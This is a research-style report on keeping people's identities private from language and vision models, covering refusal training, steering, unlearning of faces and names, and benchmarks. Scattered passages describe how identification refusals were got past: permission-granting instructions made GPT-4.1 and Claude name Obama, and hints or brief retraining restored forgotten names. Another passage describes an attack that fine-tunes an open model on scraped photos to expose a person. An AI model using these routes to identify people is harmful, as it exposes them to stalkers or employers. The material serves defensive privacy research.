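A model that always refuses to infer anything about an author can't do the first step of the loop. Krčo and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4.1 as their attacker partly because GPT-5 often refused to guess people's traits. Such refusals protect people from strangers who ask about them, but they also prevent authors and testers from finding out what a text reveals.

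A refusal could even make an unsafe text look safe. Staab and colleagues' loop stops when the guesser can no longer infer any traits. RUPTA gives a text its top privacy score when the right person is missing from the guesser's list, and IncogniText stops when the guess is wrong. If a system treated a refusal as an empty or wrong answer, all three methods would accept the Harwick post unchanged in the first round. A developer can prevent this by treating refusals as errors, but the system would still have no guess to work with.

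Under a narrower refusal, the model could infer traits but not give names. That would be enough for Staab and colleagues' loop, but not for RUPTA on biographies. The refusal would also give the person who wrote the Harwick post very little protection from a stranger, because "a teacher who rings bells in Harwick" identifies them almost as well as a name would.

### Ways round the problem

A tool can hide an author without guessing anything about them if it destroys enough of the text. One method that Frikha and colleagues tested adds random noise to a language model's internal representation of a text before the model rewrites it. With enough noise, correct guesses fell from 71.2% to 27.8%, but the result scored only 39 out of 100 for usefulness. With less noise, the text stayed readable, but the guesser was still right 62.5% of the time. This is like blacking out a face, except that more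 is lost, because the revealing details in a text are often what the author wanted to say.

Another option is to ask the author what to hide. Frikha and colleagues gave the rewriter the author's true trait instead of the guesser's answer and reasoning, but still used a guesser to decide when to stop rewriting. Correct guesses fell to 7.8%, compared with 9.5% when the rewriter relied on the guesser, though tests with other rewriting models showed no clear advantage for either method.

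A rewriter that is told which trait to hide only needs to find the evidence for it, which is easier than inferring the trait, much as verifying one identity is easier than searching a whole gallery. However, authors may not think to mention every revealing trait, such as a bell-ringing hobby. A stranger could also paste in someone else's post, claim to be a teacher, and see whether the tool changed anything. A change would suggest that the post's real author is a teacher.

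Developers could instead use a guesser during training and leave it out of the finished product. Yang and colleagues trained two small models on rewrites that GPT-4 had produced with RUPTA, and report that the small models protected people about as well as GPT-4 did. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh stopped giving GRASP's rewriter any guesses, the outside model's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 29.4% on the main test set, and from 37.7% to 38.7% on a harder one. So a trained rewriter can provide much of the protection without a guesser. But the developer still needs a model that will guess, both to produce the training examples and to test the results. Learning to rewrite also doesn't remove whatever ability to guess the small model already had.

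The most practical arrangement for a company that hosts its own models is probably to run the full loop and return only the final text. The guesser could run without restrictions inside the system, while the company's software withheld its guesses and reasoning from users. They would get most of the protection without being able to ask who wrote something.

Even so, the rewritten text reveals part of the guesser's work. Anyone who has the original can compare the two versions and see from the changed phrases where the clues were. If a stranger submitted the Harwick post and the tool replaced the essays and the bell practice, the stranger would know what to search for. They could have spotted those clues themselves in such a short post, but the comparison would be more useful with several years of someone's comments.

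The company would also see the original text and could see the guesses, which may include someone's income or place of birth. It could delete them after each request, but the author would have to trust the company to do so. Someone who gained direct access to the guesser could query it without restriction, because only the surrounding software keeps its answers private.

If the loop runs on the author's own computer, as it does in GRASP, no company has to see the text. But every user then has a working guesser that they can run on other people's posts. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh acknowledge this risk and point out that public frontier models are already better at such guessing. That defence is reasonable for now, but it weakens as developers train those models to refuse.

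## How are models trained to refuse identification, and how do deployed models behave?

The most direct way to stop a model from naming people in photographs is to train it to decline. It is hard to do this without also making the model refuse requests to find faces, because both kinds of request come with the same photographs.

### Training on pairs of requests

One solution is to train the model on pairs of examples that share an image, such as a photo of a protest. In one example, the user asks for a box around every face, and the target answer is a list of two hundred boxes. In the other, the user asks who the man on the left is, and the target answer is a short refusal.

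From simple pairs like this, a model might learn only that "box" calls for coordinates and "who" calls for a refusal. The training set therefore also needs requests whose wording points the wrong way:

| Request about the protest photo | Target answer |
|---|---|
| Put a box around every face. | Coordinates of all the faces |
| Who is the man on the left? | A refusal to name him |
| Put a box around Jane Doe. | A refusal to look for her by name, and a request to point her out |
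| Who is standing by the van? Box each of them. | Coordinates, with no names |
| Describe the photo and name the speaker. | A description that leaves out the name and explains why |

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to reproduce the target answers. For an image *x*, a request *q* and a target answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*<sub>T</sub>, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

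If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. If it gives a probability of 0.9, the token adds only 0.1.

If the developer trains on refusals alone, every training image of a person has the same target answer. The model can then bring the loss close to zero by refusing whenever a picture contains a face, whatever the user asked. A model that did this would also refuse to blur the protest photo. Pairs remove this shortcut because a rule based only on the image gives the wrong answer to half the requests. Developers normally also mix in ordinary questions about images, which helps only if enough of them involve people.

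Fine-tuning of this kind shows the model good answers but no bad ones. **Preference training** uses two answers to each request, one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where *y*⁺ is the better answer and *y*⁻ the worse one. π(*y*) is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀(*y*) is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preferences count.

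A refusal is the better answer to "who is the man on the left?" and a name is the worse one, while for "put a box around every face", the coordinates are better and a refusal is worse. Suppose refusals become twice as likely on both requests and the other answers half as likely. With β = 1, the loss on the first request falls from 0.69 to 0.22, but the loss on the second rises from 0.69 to 1.61. The average rises to 0.92, so training pushes the model away from refusing everything. With only the first request, the same change would lower the loss, and training would favor it.

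**Reinforcement learning** has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. It can penalise mistakes that nobody thought to include in the training examples, such as a name slipped into an otherwise harmless description. But the scorer has to reward accurate boxes as well as refusals, so the developer must decide how serious each kind of error is, for example how many missed faces are as bad as one leaked name.

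### Removing personal traits from the training data

In *Safe-LLaVA*, Kim, Sirnam and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to try to stop a VLM from stating people's age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight. Most of these traits can't identify someone on their own, but they narrow down who a person could be.

They started from the two public datasets used to train LLaVA, an open VLM. One contains 558,000 captioned images and the other 665,000 samples of questions and answers, about 1.2 million in all. Between them, the datasets mentioned gender more than 400,000 times and age about 54,000 times. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o check every sample and apply one of three rules:

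1. If the question asks about one of the traits, replace the answer with a standard refusal.
2. If only the answer mentions a trait, make it more general. "A young Asian man is reading a book" becomes "A person is reading a book".
3. If neither mentions a trait, leave the sample alone.

The cleaning took about 3 billion tokens. To check it, the researchers reviewed 500 random samples by hand. According to the supplement to *Safe-LLaVA*, 146 of these contained a trait, and GPT-4o had fixed 132. It had missed five and flagged nine without fixing them properly. If these 500 are typical, around 34,000 of the 1.2 million samples still mention a trait after cleaning. GPT-4o also flagged 28 samples that the reviewers thought were fine.

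Kim and colleagues then trained one copy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5 on the original data and another on the cleaned data. They compared the two on a new test called PRISM, which has 2,200 images and 13 prompts for each image. Five prompts ask directly about a trait, and five more do the same but tell the model not to refuse. The other three ask for a general description of the picture, the people in it or what they are doing. A separate language model judges the answers.

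| Result on PRISM | Trained on original data | Trained on cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions refused | 9.6% | 98.5% |
| Questions refused when told not to refuse | 7.1% | 96.3% |
| Descriptions that mention none of the five traits | 6.3% | 91.6% |

These figures use GPT as the judge. Gemini rated 19.3% of the same descriptions clean before and 92.4% after, so the size of the improvement depends somewhat on the judge, but it is very large either way.

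When a prompt told the cleaned model not to refuse, it refused only 81.4% of questions about eye colour, compared with 100% for each of the other four traits. Eye colour was the rarest of the five in the training questions, with 176 mentions compared with 21,000 for age. That may explain the lower refusal rate, although a smaller model trained on the same data did better. If rare topics are the weak point, a developer training a model not to name people should worry about unusual requests, such as "whose dad is this?"

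Telling a model to protect privacy was much less effective. The researchers told four open models to answer without revealing private biometric information, and tested them on 250 PRISM samples. The best model refused only 8.5% of direct questions as scored by GPT, or 26.5% as scored by Gemini.

GPT-4o refused every direct question, but only 36.2% of its descriptions omitted all five traits. It had apparently learned to decline questions about a trait but not to leave the trait out of an ordinary description. A model trained only on "who is this?" might likewise refuse that question but put the person's name in a caption. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 2.4% of direct questions, and 4.8% of its descriptions omitted all five traits. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models.

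PRISM doesn't test whether a model will name anyone, and it includes no protective task. The cleaned model might have lost some ability to find faces, and the test wouldn't show it. The supplement reports that the cleaned model did about as well as the original on five general tests, slightly worse on two and better on three, but those scores exclude questions about people.

Refusing to state traits can also hinder protection. A model that won't estimate anyone's age can't carry out "blur all the children", and one that calls everybody "a person" will have trouble helping a user point out one protester among two hundred. A developer who adapts this method to names would probably want to keep descriptions of visible features, such as "the woman in the red jacket", and remove only the names.

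Kim and colleagues argue that cleaning the data deals with the root cause, while training a finished model to refuse does not. That seems only partly right, because their cleaned data includes many examples of refusals and so also trains the model to refuse. LLaVA also starts from an image encoder and a language model that other developers trained on uncleaned data, and these probably still represent age, gender and race.

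### Recognising that something is private

To shield people, a model has to recognize private information. Samson, Barazani and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models*, asked VLMs whether pictures contained such information. Their test, PrivBench, has 160 private images and 160 harmless ones, such as landscapes and food. The private images cover faces, fingerprints, tattoos, passports, number plates, bank cards, private messages and nudity. They built a separate training set in which a user and an assistant discuss pictures and their privacy risks.

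Fine-tuning on just 100 of those training images was enough to reach an F1 of 85% on PrivBench, though a model that called every image private would score 67%. The skill also carried over to new kinds of object. A model trained only on faces and number plates became good at recognising credit cards.

A harder version of the test replaces the landscapes with lookalikes, including dolls, fake bank cards and blurred faces. A model that can distinguish a blurred face from a clear one could help check a protest photo before its owner posts it. However, Samson and colleagues' models give only a yes or no for the whole image, so they wouldn't show the user where a face had been left unblurred. This training also doesn't teach a model what to do about private content. The right response to a passport photo might be to cover the name, refuse to read it out or warn the user.

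Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating Cerberus*, chose refusal, and they got it without any further training. Their method, **steering**, changes a model's internal calculations directly. It works in three steps:

1. Give the language model inside a VLM some sentences that contain private details and some that don't. Record its internal state, a long list of numbers, at each layer.
2. Pair the two kinds of sentence at random and subtract one state from the other. Then find the direction along which these differences are largest.
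3. Add a multiple of that direction to the weights of selected layers.

In symbols, if Δ<sub>ij</sub> is the difference between the states for a private sentence *i* and a harmless sentence *j*, the direction *v* and the new weights *W* are

$$v=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\sum_{i,j}(v\cdot\Delta_{ij})^2, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W + c\,v$$

If each state had only two numbers, two differences might be (2, 0.1) and (1.8, −0.1). Their squares sum to about 7.2 along the first axis and 0.02 along the second, so *v* points almost exactly along the first. The setting *c* controls how hard the model is pushed in that direction. The model still reads out private details if *c* is too small, and starts refusing harmless requests if it is too large.

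Zhang and colleagues asked three versions of LLaVA-Next to read out addresses, email addresses and phone numbers from images of tables containing invented personal details, and from celebrity portraits with invented contact details printed beside them. Before steering, the models refused fewer than 2% of these requests. After steering, they refused an average of 93.3%, ranging from 84.5% to 100%. The steered models refused at most 1.3% of a set of general image questions.

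The simpler alternative was to put a privacy warning in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. This had little effect on one of the three models, and the other two refused every request, including the harmless ones.

The 93.3% figure needs some care because the researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases and counted nonsense, which steering can cause, as a refusal. Steering works only if the model has already learned to refuse harmful requests. In some failures, the steered model combined the printed name with a description of the face to guess where the person lived.

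The biggest gap for a tool that shields people is that the harmless questions all came with images that contained no private information. "Read out every phone number" and "cover every phone number" both involve private information, so pushing the model to refuse whenever it detects such information could block both. Zhang and colleagues didn't test requests to cover things, or whether steering stops a model from naming someone from a face. A version for shielding people would need a direction that separates requests to reveal a detail from requests to hide it, which means collecting internal states from pairs of such requests about the same image.

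### How OpenAI tested GPT-4V

Before OpenAI released image input for GPT-4 in 2023, it ran an early test of whether a commercial model would name people in photos. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes testing the model on photos of celebrities and members of Congress from public datasets, and of employees, who stood in for private and semi-private individuals. After training, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify these people, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

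The accuracy tests gave the model five possible answers, so a model that recognised nobody and guessed would have been right about 20% of the time. A score of 0% therefore shows that the model was declining to answer, but does not show whether it could still recognise the people. OpenAI's description of having "steered" the model towards these results suggests the same.

Only photos of people the model can recognize, such as celebrities, can show whether refusing prevents an identification. A model trained on web captions has probably never learned a typical employee's name, so it would be unlikely to name one even without refusal training. The employee photos can still show whether the model refuses consistently.

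OpenAI made the refusals deliberately broad. The model was also meant to decline to say whether two photos showed the same person, to state someone's age or race, or to guess at things a picture can't show. For example, if a user uploaded a portrait and asked for the person's personality type, the desired answer in the training data was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." OpenAI collected examples like this from its adversarial testers and had people review them.

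Rules this broad also block protective requests such as "blur everyone except me". The company described its refusals concerning people as "fairly broad but imperfect" and said it wanted to make them more precise. Part of the pressure came from blind users, who wanted descriptions of the people around them.

The system card covers refusals in detail but includes no test of whether the model could still find people in order to hide them.

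OpenAI later did something similar for voices. ConductAtlas, a website that records AI companies' published commitments, reports that an early version of GPT-4o refused to identify speakers by voice in 83% of the cases where it should have, and that the released version did so in 98%.

### What developers promise and what models do

Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains how to have Claude locate parts of an image, which covers the first half of the task in general terms. Its examples are tables, form fields, charts and buttons, not faces, so it doesn't show how well Claude would find two hundred protesters.

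The guide does describe how Claude shrinks large images before processing them and gives coordinates for the smaller version. A photo 3,840 pixels wide becomes 2,576 pixels wide on recent models, so a face that Claude places 1,000 pixels from the left edge is about 1,490 pixels from it in the original. A program that didn't convert the coordinates would blur the wrong part of the picture and leave the face clear. Shrinking also removes detail. A face 40 pixels wide at the back of the crowd would end up about 27 pixels wide, smaller than one of the 28-pixel squares in which Claude processes images.

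On identifying people, Anthropic's image guide says only that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do ...". The guide makes no exception for public figures.

Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* shows developers how to get bounding boxes from Gemini, each with a text label. For a picture of a crowd, the label would normally be something like "person", but the format also allows a name. A developer using these boxes in a shielding tool would need to check the labels for names or restrict them to a fixed list.

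Models from different companies have responded very differently when asked to identify people in photos. In July 2025, six models were given a photo of Barack Obama and told to name every notable person in it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL all named him, while GPT-4.1 refused. Claude Sonnet 4 described a person speaking in what looked like a library or bookshop, without naming him or explicitly refusing. Searching only for typical refusal phrases would have missed that answer, even though it kept his name private as well as a refusal would.

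The models that named people were not always right. When shown a poster for a new superhero film, Gemini correctly named all four actors, while Mistral named five people who were not in the film. A wrong name can do as much harm as a right one if somebody acts on it, so the test needs to count both right and wrong names.

The developers of all six models have since released newer ones, which may behave differently. A company can change its policy between versions, or accidentally weaken a model's refusals while retraining it for another purpose. A result from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how current models behave.

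General principles don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Either value could support complying with or refusing a request to "blur Jane Doe", because finding her in the picture might protect her from an employer or confirm to a stalker that she was there.

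Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. A developer would need examples much closer to the Jane Doe request to train consistent behaviour.

The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so only testing a particular model can establish whether it names people.

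### "Will not" and "cannot"

A model that fails to name someone may be refusing, or it may not know who the person is. The wording of its answer often doesn't show which. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" sounds as if the model is unable to answer, but OpenAI trained GPT-4V to say it as a refusal. Anthropic uses both "cannot" and "refuses" in one sentence about Claude.

The 2025 comparison shows that such answers can be misleading. A second set of instructions told the models that they had permission to name people and specified how the reply should begin. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 then both named Obama, so they had been able to identify him all along. When GPT-4.1 received the same instructions with a photo of a man who had little public profile, it replied "I don't know", revealing a real inability that the refusal had hidden.

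When asked about the same man, Mistral replied that it couldn't identify people in images, even though it had just named Obama under identical instructions.

Counting too many replies as refusals can also make a model look more cautious than it is. On Kim and colleagues' test, InternVL 3 appeared to refuse 63% of direct questions about people's traits, far more than the other open models that had not been trained on the cleaned data. But many of these replies said only that the trait was difficult to determine from the image, and the model might have answered if the picture had been clearer.

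This matters most to someone who uses a model to check whether a photo is safe. Suppose a protester blurs her face in a photo and asks a model, "Can you tell who this is?" If it replies "I can't identify people in images", she may conclude that the blur worked. But the model might have given the same answer to the original photo, and another model, or the same one with different instructions, might recognise her from what is still visible. Refusals can also make an unsafe text look anonymous.

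A more honest reply would be "I don't name people from their appearance, so this doesn't tell you whether someone else could." That is true whether or not the model recognises her, and it doesn't reveal whether it does. A developer could use this wording in the target answers during training, for both celebrities and strangers.

A simple calculation shows why testers need to separate the two as well. Let *r* be the share of requests that a model refuses and *a* the share of its remaining answers that are correct. The share of people it correctly names is

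$$(1-r)\times a$$

A model that refuses 98% of the time and is right in 90% of its other answers correctly names 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8% of people. A model that never refuses but is right only 1.8% of the time names the same share, so the two models score the same on a test that reports only how many people were correctly named. But if someone finds a way around the refusals, the first model will correctly name 90% of people, while the second will still name 1.8%.

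A developer can measure *a* by running the same photos through the model before refusal training, or through a private copy with the refusals removed. The photos should include people the model could demonstrably identify at the start. Measuring *a* is harder for outsiders who can use only the finished product, because every refusal hides the information they need.

The two kinds of protection also fail for different reasons. A refusal lasts only as long as whoever controls the model wants it to. In its 2023 system card, OpenAI asked whether models should be allowed to identify public figures such as Alan Turing.

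A model that can't recognize the protester can't identify her under any policy, but that inability may not last. The next model may learn her name from a single captioned newspaper photo, and only a refusal would then stop it from naming her.

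## Can knowledge of who people are be removed from a model?

Suppose a VLM has learned Jane Doe's name from a captioned newspaper photo, and she asks the developer to remove it. Refusal training would leave the name in the model's weights. Retraining from scratch without the photo would remove the name, but it costs far too much to repeat for every request. **Unlearning** is a cheaper substitute that changes the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data.

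Researchers differ on what the model should forget. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that making the model forget what a face looks like is pointless, because the user can already see it. The paper aims to remove the private information attached to the face, such as a name, an address or a medical record. *Single Image Unlearning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) aims only to break the link between the face and the name, so that the model stops recognising Donald Trump in photos but retains the fact that he has been president. For a tool that shields people, breaking this link matters most, but the tool must still find faces in order to blur them.

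### How unlearning works

Most methods use two sets of examples. The **forget set** contains pictures of the people the model should forget, with questions and answers about them. The **retain set** contains examples of what it should still know. A typical method minimises

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

Both terms on the right are ordinary fine-tuning losses. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the forget set, a technique called **gradient ascent**. The weight λ controls how strongly training protects the retain set. Some methods leave out the second term, and others replace it with a penalty for any change in the model's output on the retain set.

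Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. If the model gives "Jane Doe" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.1. Cutting the probability to 0.01 raises the loss to 4.6, and cutting it to 0.0001 raises it to 9.2. The second cut raises the loss about as much as the first, even though a user would hardly notice it, so training goes on changing weights that the model needs for other things.

**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) eases off as the answer becomes unlikely. It treats the correct answer as the worse half of a preference pair that has no better half. Its loss on the forget set is

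$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model now gives the answer, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β sets how quickly the pressure fades. With β = 1, the loss starts at 1.39. It is 0.19 once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its old value, and 0.02 at a hundredth, so there is little left to gain from going further.

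Developers can also replace every answer in the forget set with "I don't know" or "I cannot answer that" and train the model as usual. This is refusal training for a particular list of people, and it can reveal who is on the list. If the model guesses at strangers' names but declines to answer questions about Jane Doe, a user can infer that she asked to be forgotten.

### Tests with invented people

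Nobody outside a company knows exactly what its model has learned about a private person, so most benchmarks use invented ones. Ma and colleagues' FIUBench has 400 computer-generated faces, each with an invented name, address, health record and criminal history, and 20 questions about them. The researchers fine-tuned two open VLMs on these facts and then tried to make each model forget 20 of the people. For comparison, they trained a model on only the other 380, to show what perfect forgetting would look like. These are the results for the smaller model, LLaVA-Phi:

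| Method | Usefulness | Key facts revealed | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the 20 people | 88.6 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 61.6 | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for change | 78.2 | 41.2 | 42.1 |
| Training to refuse | 64.5 | 6.9 | 64.2 |

Usefulness combines answers about the other 380 people with scores on general image tests. Even the model that was never trained on the 20 people revealed 13.3% of the key facts about them, presumably by guessing. The last column comes from a **membership inference attack**, which uses the probabilities a model gives to words to estimate whether those words were in its training data.

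The refusing model revealed the fewest facts but had by far the highest membership score, so it still contained the facts it had stopped giving. Gradient ascent removed the facts but also made the model about half as useful. When Ma and colleagues reworded each question three times, the refusing model revealed no more than before, so a test that relied on paraphrases would have missed the facts that remained in the model.

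A second benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, has 500 invented people and 153 celebrities. In *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) use the celebrities to check for unintended damage, and test forgetting with reworded questions and new poses of the same faces. When they used gradient ascent to make LLaVA-1.5 forget 25 people, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell from 51.7% to 44.4%, but its accuracy on the people it should have remembered fell almost as much, from 46.1% to 39.1%. By this measure, the model became generally worse rather than selectively forgetting the 25 people.

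*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 methods for making a model forget 20 of 200 invented authors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's knowledge of those 20 scored 0.35 before unlearning, compared with 0.19 for a model that had never seen them. Four methods reduced the score to zero, but also reduced the score for the other 180 authors to zero. Preference training towards "I don't know" did best, lowering the score to 0.22 for the 20 authors and from 0.51 to 0.48 for the rest. Simply training on "I don't know" answers barely lowered the score for the 20 authors, to 0.33.

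Results like these can depend heavily on training settings. *MMUnlearner* (2025), which presents a method that changes only selected weights, reports that even minor changes to those settings could reduce a model's accuracy to 0%.

### Tests with real people

Invented people may be unusually easy for a model to forget because it learns about them in one short round of fine-tuning, whereas it may have learned a celebrity's name from thousands of captions.

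Li and colleagues tested unlearning on what their models had already learned, mainly the identity of Donald Trump. Their method needs one photo of him. It trains the model on a false name, such as "Jacob Campbell", and a false description, along with examples meant to preserve other knowledge. They then tested the model on other photos.

Every method they compared scored 100% on the training photo, so a developer who tested only the photo that Jane Doe sent in would have seen no difference between the methods. On the other photos, a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA trained to say "I do not know" passed only 10.7% of the time, while Li and colleagues' method passed 90%.

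In a family photo, the altered model also misnamed Melania Trump, although it recognised her when she was shown alone. Li and colleagues regard this as a "positive butterfly effect", but false names can cause problems because they might belong to real people.

The strongest recent results on real faces come from Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They chose ten celebrities whom Qwen2.5-VL-3B could already recognise, and compared 13 ways of making it forget three of them. They asked for each person's name, and also asked yes-or-no questions about whether the photo showed a particular celebrity. Here are some of the results:

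| Method | Forgotten people not named | Remembered people named | Forgotten people not confirmed in yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.7% | 81.1% | 2.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| RAZOR | 94.0% | 40.3% | 7.0% |
| MMUnlearner | 100.0% | 86.9% | 59.0% |
| HFRU | 99.7% | 99.1% | 96.0% |

After unlearning with RAZOR, the model rarely named the three celebrities but still confirmed who they were 93% of the time. Someone looking for Jane Doe already knows her name, so a model like this would help them pick her out of a crowd.

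*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduced HFRU, which retrains only the image encoder, using reinforcement learning that penalises answers containing the forgotten name. HFRU did best by a wide margin, and the model's average score on four general image tests was slightly higher than before. The same five researchers developed HFRU and ran the comparison, so the result needs an independent test, preferably with far more than three people to forget.

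### Where the model stores the link

If a developer knew which weights connect a face to private facts, they could change only those weights. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for these weights in LLaVA-1.5, using invented people. They asked the model where the person in a photo lived, then swapped in a photo of someone else so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Next, they restored the original signals in one part of the model at a time to see which part brought the answer back.

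The strongest effect for faces came from the MLPs (blocks that process each token separately) in layers 7 to 12 of the language model, while for written names it came from layers 0 to 5. Removing knowledge of a person's face may therefore leave a model able to answer questions that use their name, or the reverse.

Their method, PAVA, retrains only the most important of these blocks. It uses NPO to suppress the private facts and trains the model to keep its earlier answers about the same person's hair, clothes and surroundings. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correct answers about the forgotten people fell from 84% to 36%, and those about other people fell from 83.4% to 74.9%. PAVA needs no retain set, so the developer doesn't have to gather personal data about people who have not asked to be forgotten.

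Ko and colleagues found that identity and ordinary vision overlap most in the image encoder and the part that connects it to the language model, so changes there carry the greatest risk of damage. HFRU changes the encoder, yet it did very well. This may be because Lin and colleagues tested it on celebrities from the model's original training, while Ko and colleagues used invented people added later. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3-VL and found no single part that consistently controlled access to identity.

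### Can the model still find the face?

Some evidence suggests that a model can forget who someone is and still see them properly. In *AIM*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that a vision-language model's internal states cluster by person for questions about identity, but by question type for questions about what is visible. They report that their unlearning method preserved visual perception on photos of the forgotten people. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) tests for this with a benchmark that pairs private facts to forget with ordinary questions about the same image.

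But answering a question about someone's hair is much easier than finding them in a crowd. FIUBench, MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR and the experiments by Li and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and Ko and colleagues did not measure face detection or blurring after unlearning. Their closest measurements were general image tests, some of which required the model to count or locate objects.

This gap matters most for methods that change the encoder. If unlearning makes the model less sensitive to Jane Doe's features, it might miss her face while finding everyone else's. Her request for more privacy would then have left her as the only person unblurred. A developer could check for this by comparing the boxes the model draws on photos of forgotten people before and after unlearning.

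### Bringing the knowledge back

A hint sometimes leads a model to name a person it was meant to forget. Lin and colleagues added short descriptions to their questions, such as "He is a veteran football coach known for leading competitive teams" for Alex Ferguson. With a method called SLUG, the model failed to name the forgotten person in 95.7% of photos without the hints and 67.3% with them. The model may have guessed some of the names from the hint alone. The hints did not change HFRU's result.

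Models that reason before answering can also leak information through their reasoning. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that older unlearning methods often left information there that the model was supposed to forget.

Brief retraining is a more demanding test. Lin and colleagues retrained each unlearned model on photos of the forgotten celebrities, with the original model's answers as labels, and then tested it on other photos. Most methods failed. Retraining on 1% of the photos (12 to 15 pictures) cut SLUG's effectiveness by more than 80%. MMUnlearner was the most resistant, and its forgetting lasted until the researchers used at least half the photos. Retraining on unrelated pictures did not restore the models' ability to name the celebrities.

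This test does not clearly show whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned the faces again. A useful control would be to give the same photos to a similar model that had never known these people. If the unlearned model learned their names much faster than the control model, some of the old knowledge had probably survived.

Ko and colleagues largely avoided the problem by retraining on some of the forgotten people and testing on the others. After gradient ascent, retraining on 30% of them raised the share of correct answers about the other 70% by 30.4 percentage points. The retraining supplied no facts about those people, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. After PAVA, the rise was only 2.9 points. They add that this "does not certify removal", since a better attack might recover more.

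Similar things happen in dedicated face recognition models. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that after a little retraining, one unlearned model again relied on the eyes, nose and mouth of the person it was meant to forget.

### Forgetting a name and losing the ability to match faces

Even perfect unlearning of this kind removes only what the model knows about the people on a list and leaves its general ability to compare faces intact.

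Suppose the model retains no trace of Jane Doe's name. A user uploads the protest photo with a second picture labelled "Jane Doe" and asks whether she is in the crowd. Because the user has supplied the name, the model only has to match two faces. A method that changes only the language model leaves the image encoder's embeddings of those faces unchanged. An AI agent could also get the labelled picture from a web search instead of from the user.

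The main benchmarks do not test whether a model picks up forgotten facts again from the material in a request. Liu and colleagues warn that this may happen but leave it to future work, and FIUBench does not test it either.

*Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) describes some face recognition research with a stricter goal, which aims to make chosen people impossible to verify. For Jane Doe, this would mean pushing the similarity between her photos below the threshold for a match, so a reference picture would no longer help anyone find her. But the request "blur everyone except me" would also stop working for her.

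The other 199 protesters would still be exposed, because the system could compare their faces as well as before. To protect them in the same way, the developer would need to know who they were and have their photos. Removing the ability to compare anyone's face is closer to adversarial training of the encoder, which makes it harder for the model to describe people.

### Teaching a model a new face

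A model that has never learned Jane Doe's name can also learn it later from someone who wants to expose her. *DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls this **identity-affiliation learning**. An attacker collects photos of a person from social media, generates more, and writes captions that include the person's name and perhaps their partner, colleagues or car. The attacker then fine-tunes an open VLM on the captioned photos and offers the model to the public.

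Miao and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-1.5 with about 25 images of each person, some of which they kept for testing. In the simplest scenario, with one person per picture, the model revealed the person's identity in 94.0% of tests with general requests for a description and 95.2% with more pointed questions. They had not applied unlearning to the model first, but unlearning would not obviously prevent the same attack. They measured success only on photos of the targets, so the results do not show how often the model would misidentify a stranger as a target.

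They also propose a defence that people can apply to their own photos before posting them. It makes changes too faint to see, which push the encoder's representation of each photo away from its normal position. When every photo in the attacker's training set was protected, the attack's success rate fell to 2.1% for general requests and 7.2% for pointed questions. When one photo in five was unprotected, the rates were still 50.7% and 66.5%.

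A few pictures posted by friends could therefore undo much of the benefit. Cleaning the protected photos with an image-generating model before training also brought success back to around 30%. Miao and colleagues computed the changes separately for each VLM they tested, but someone posting a photo can't know which model an attacker will use.

### Keeping names out of the training data

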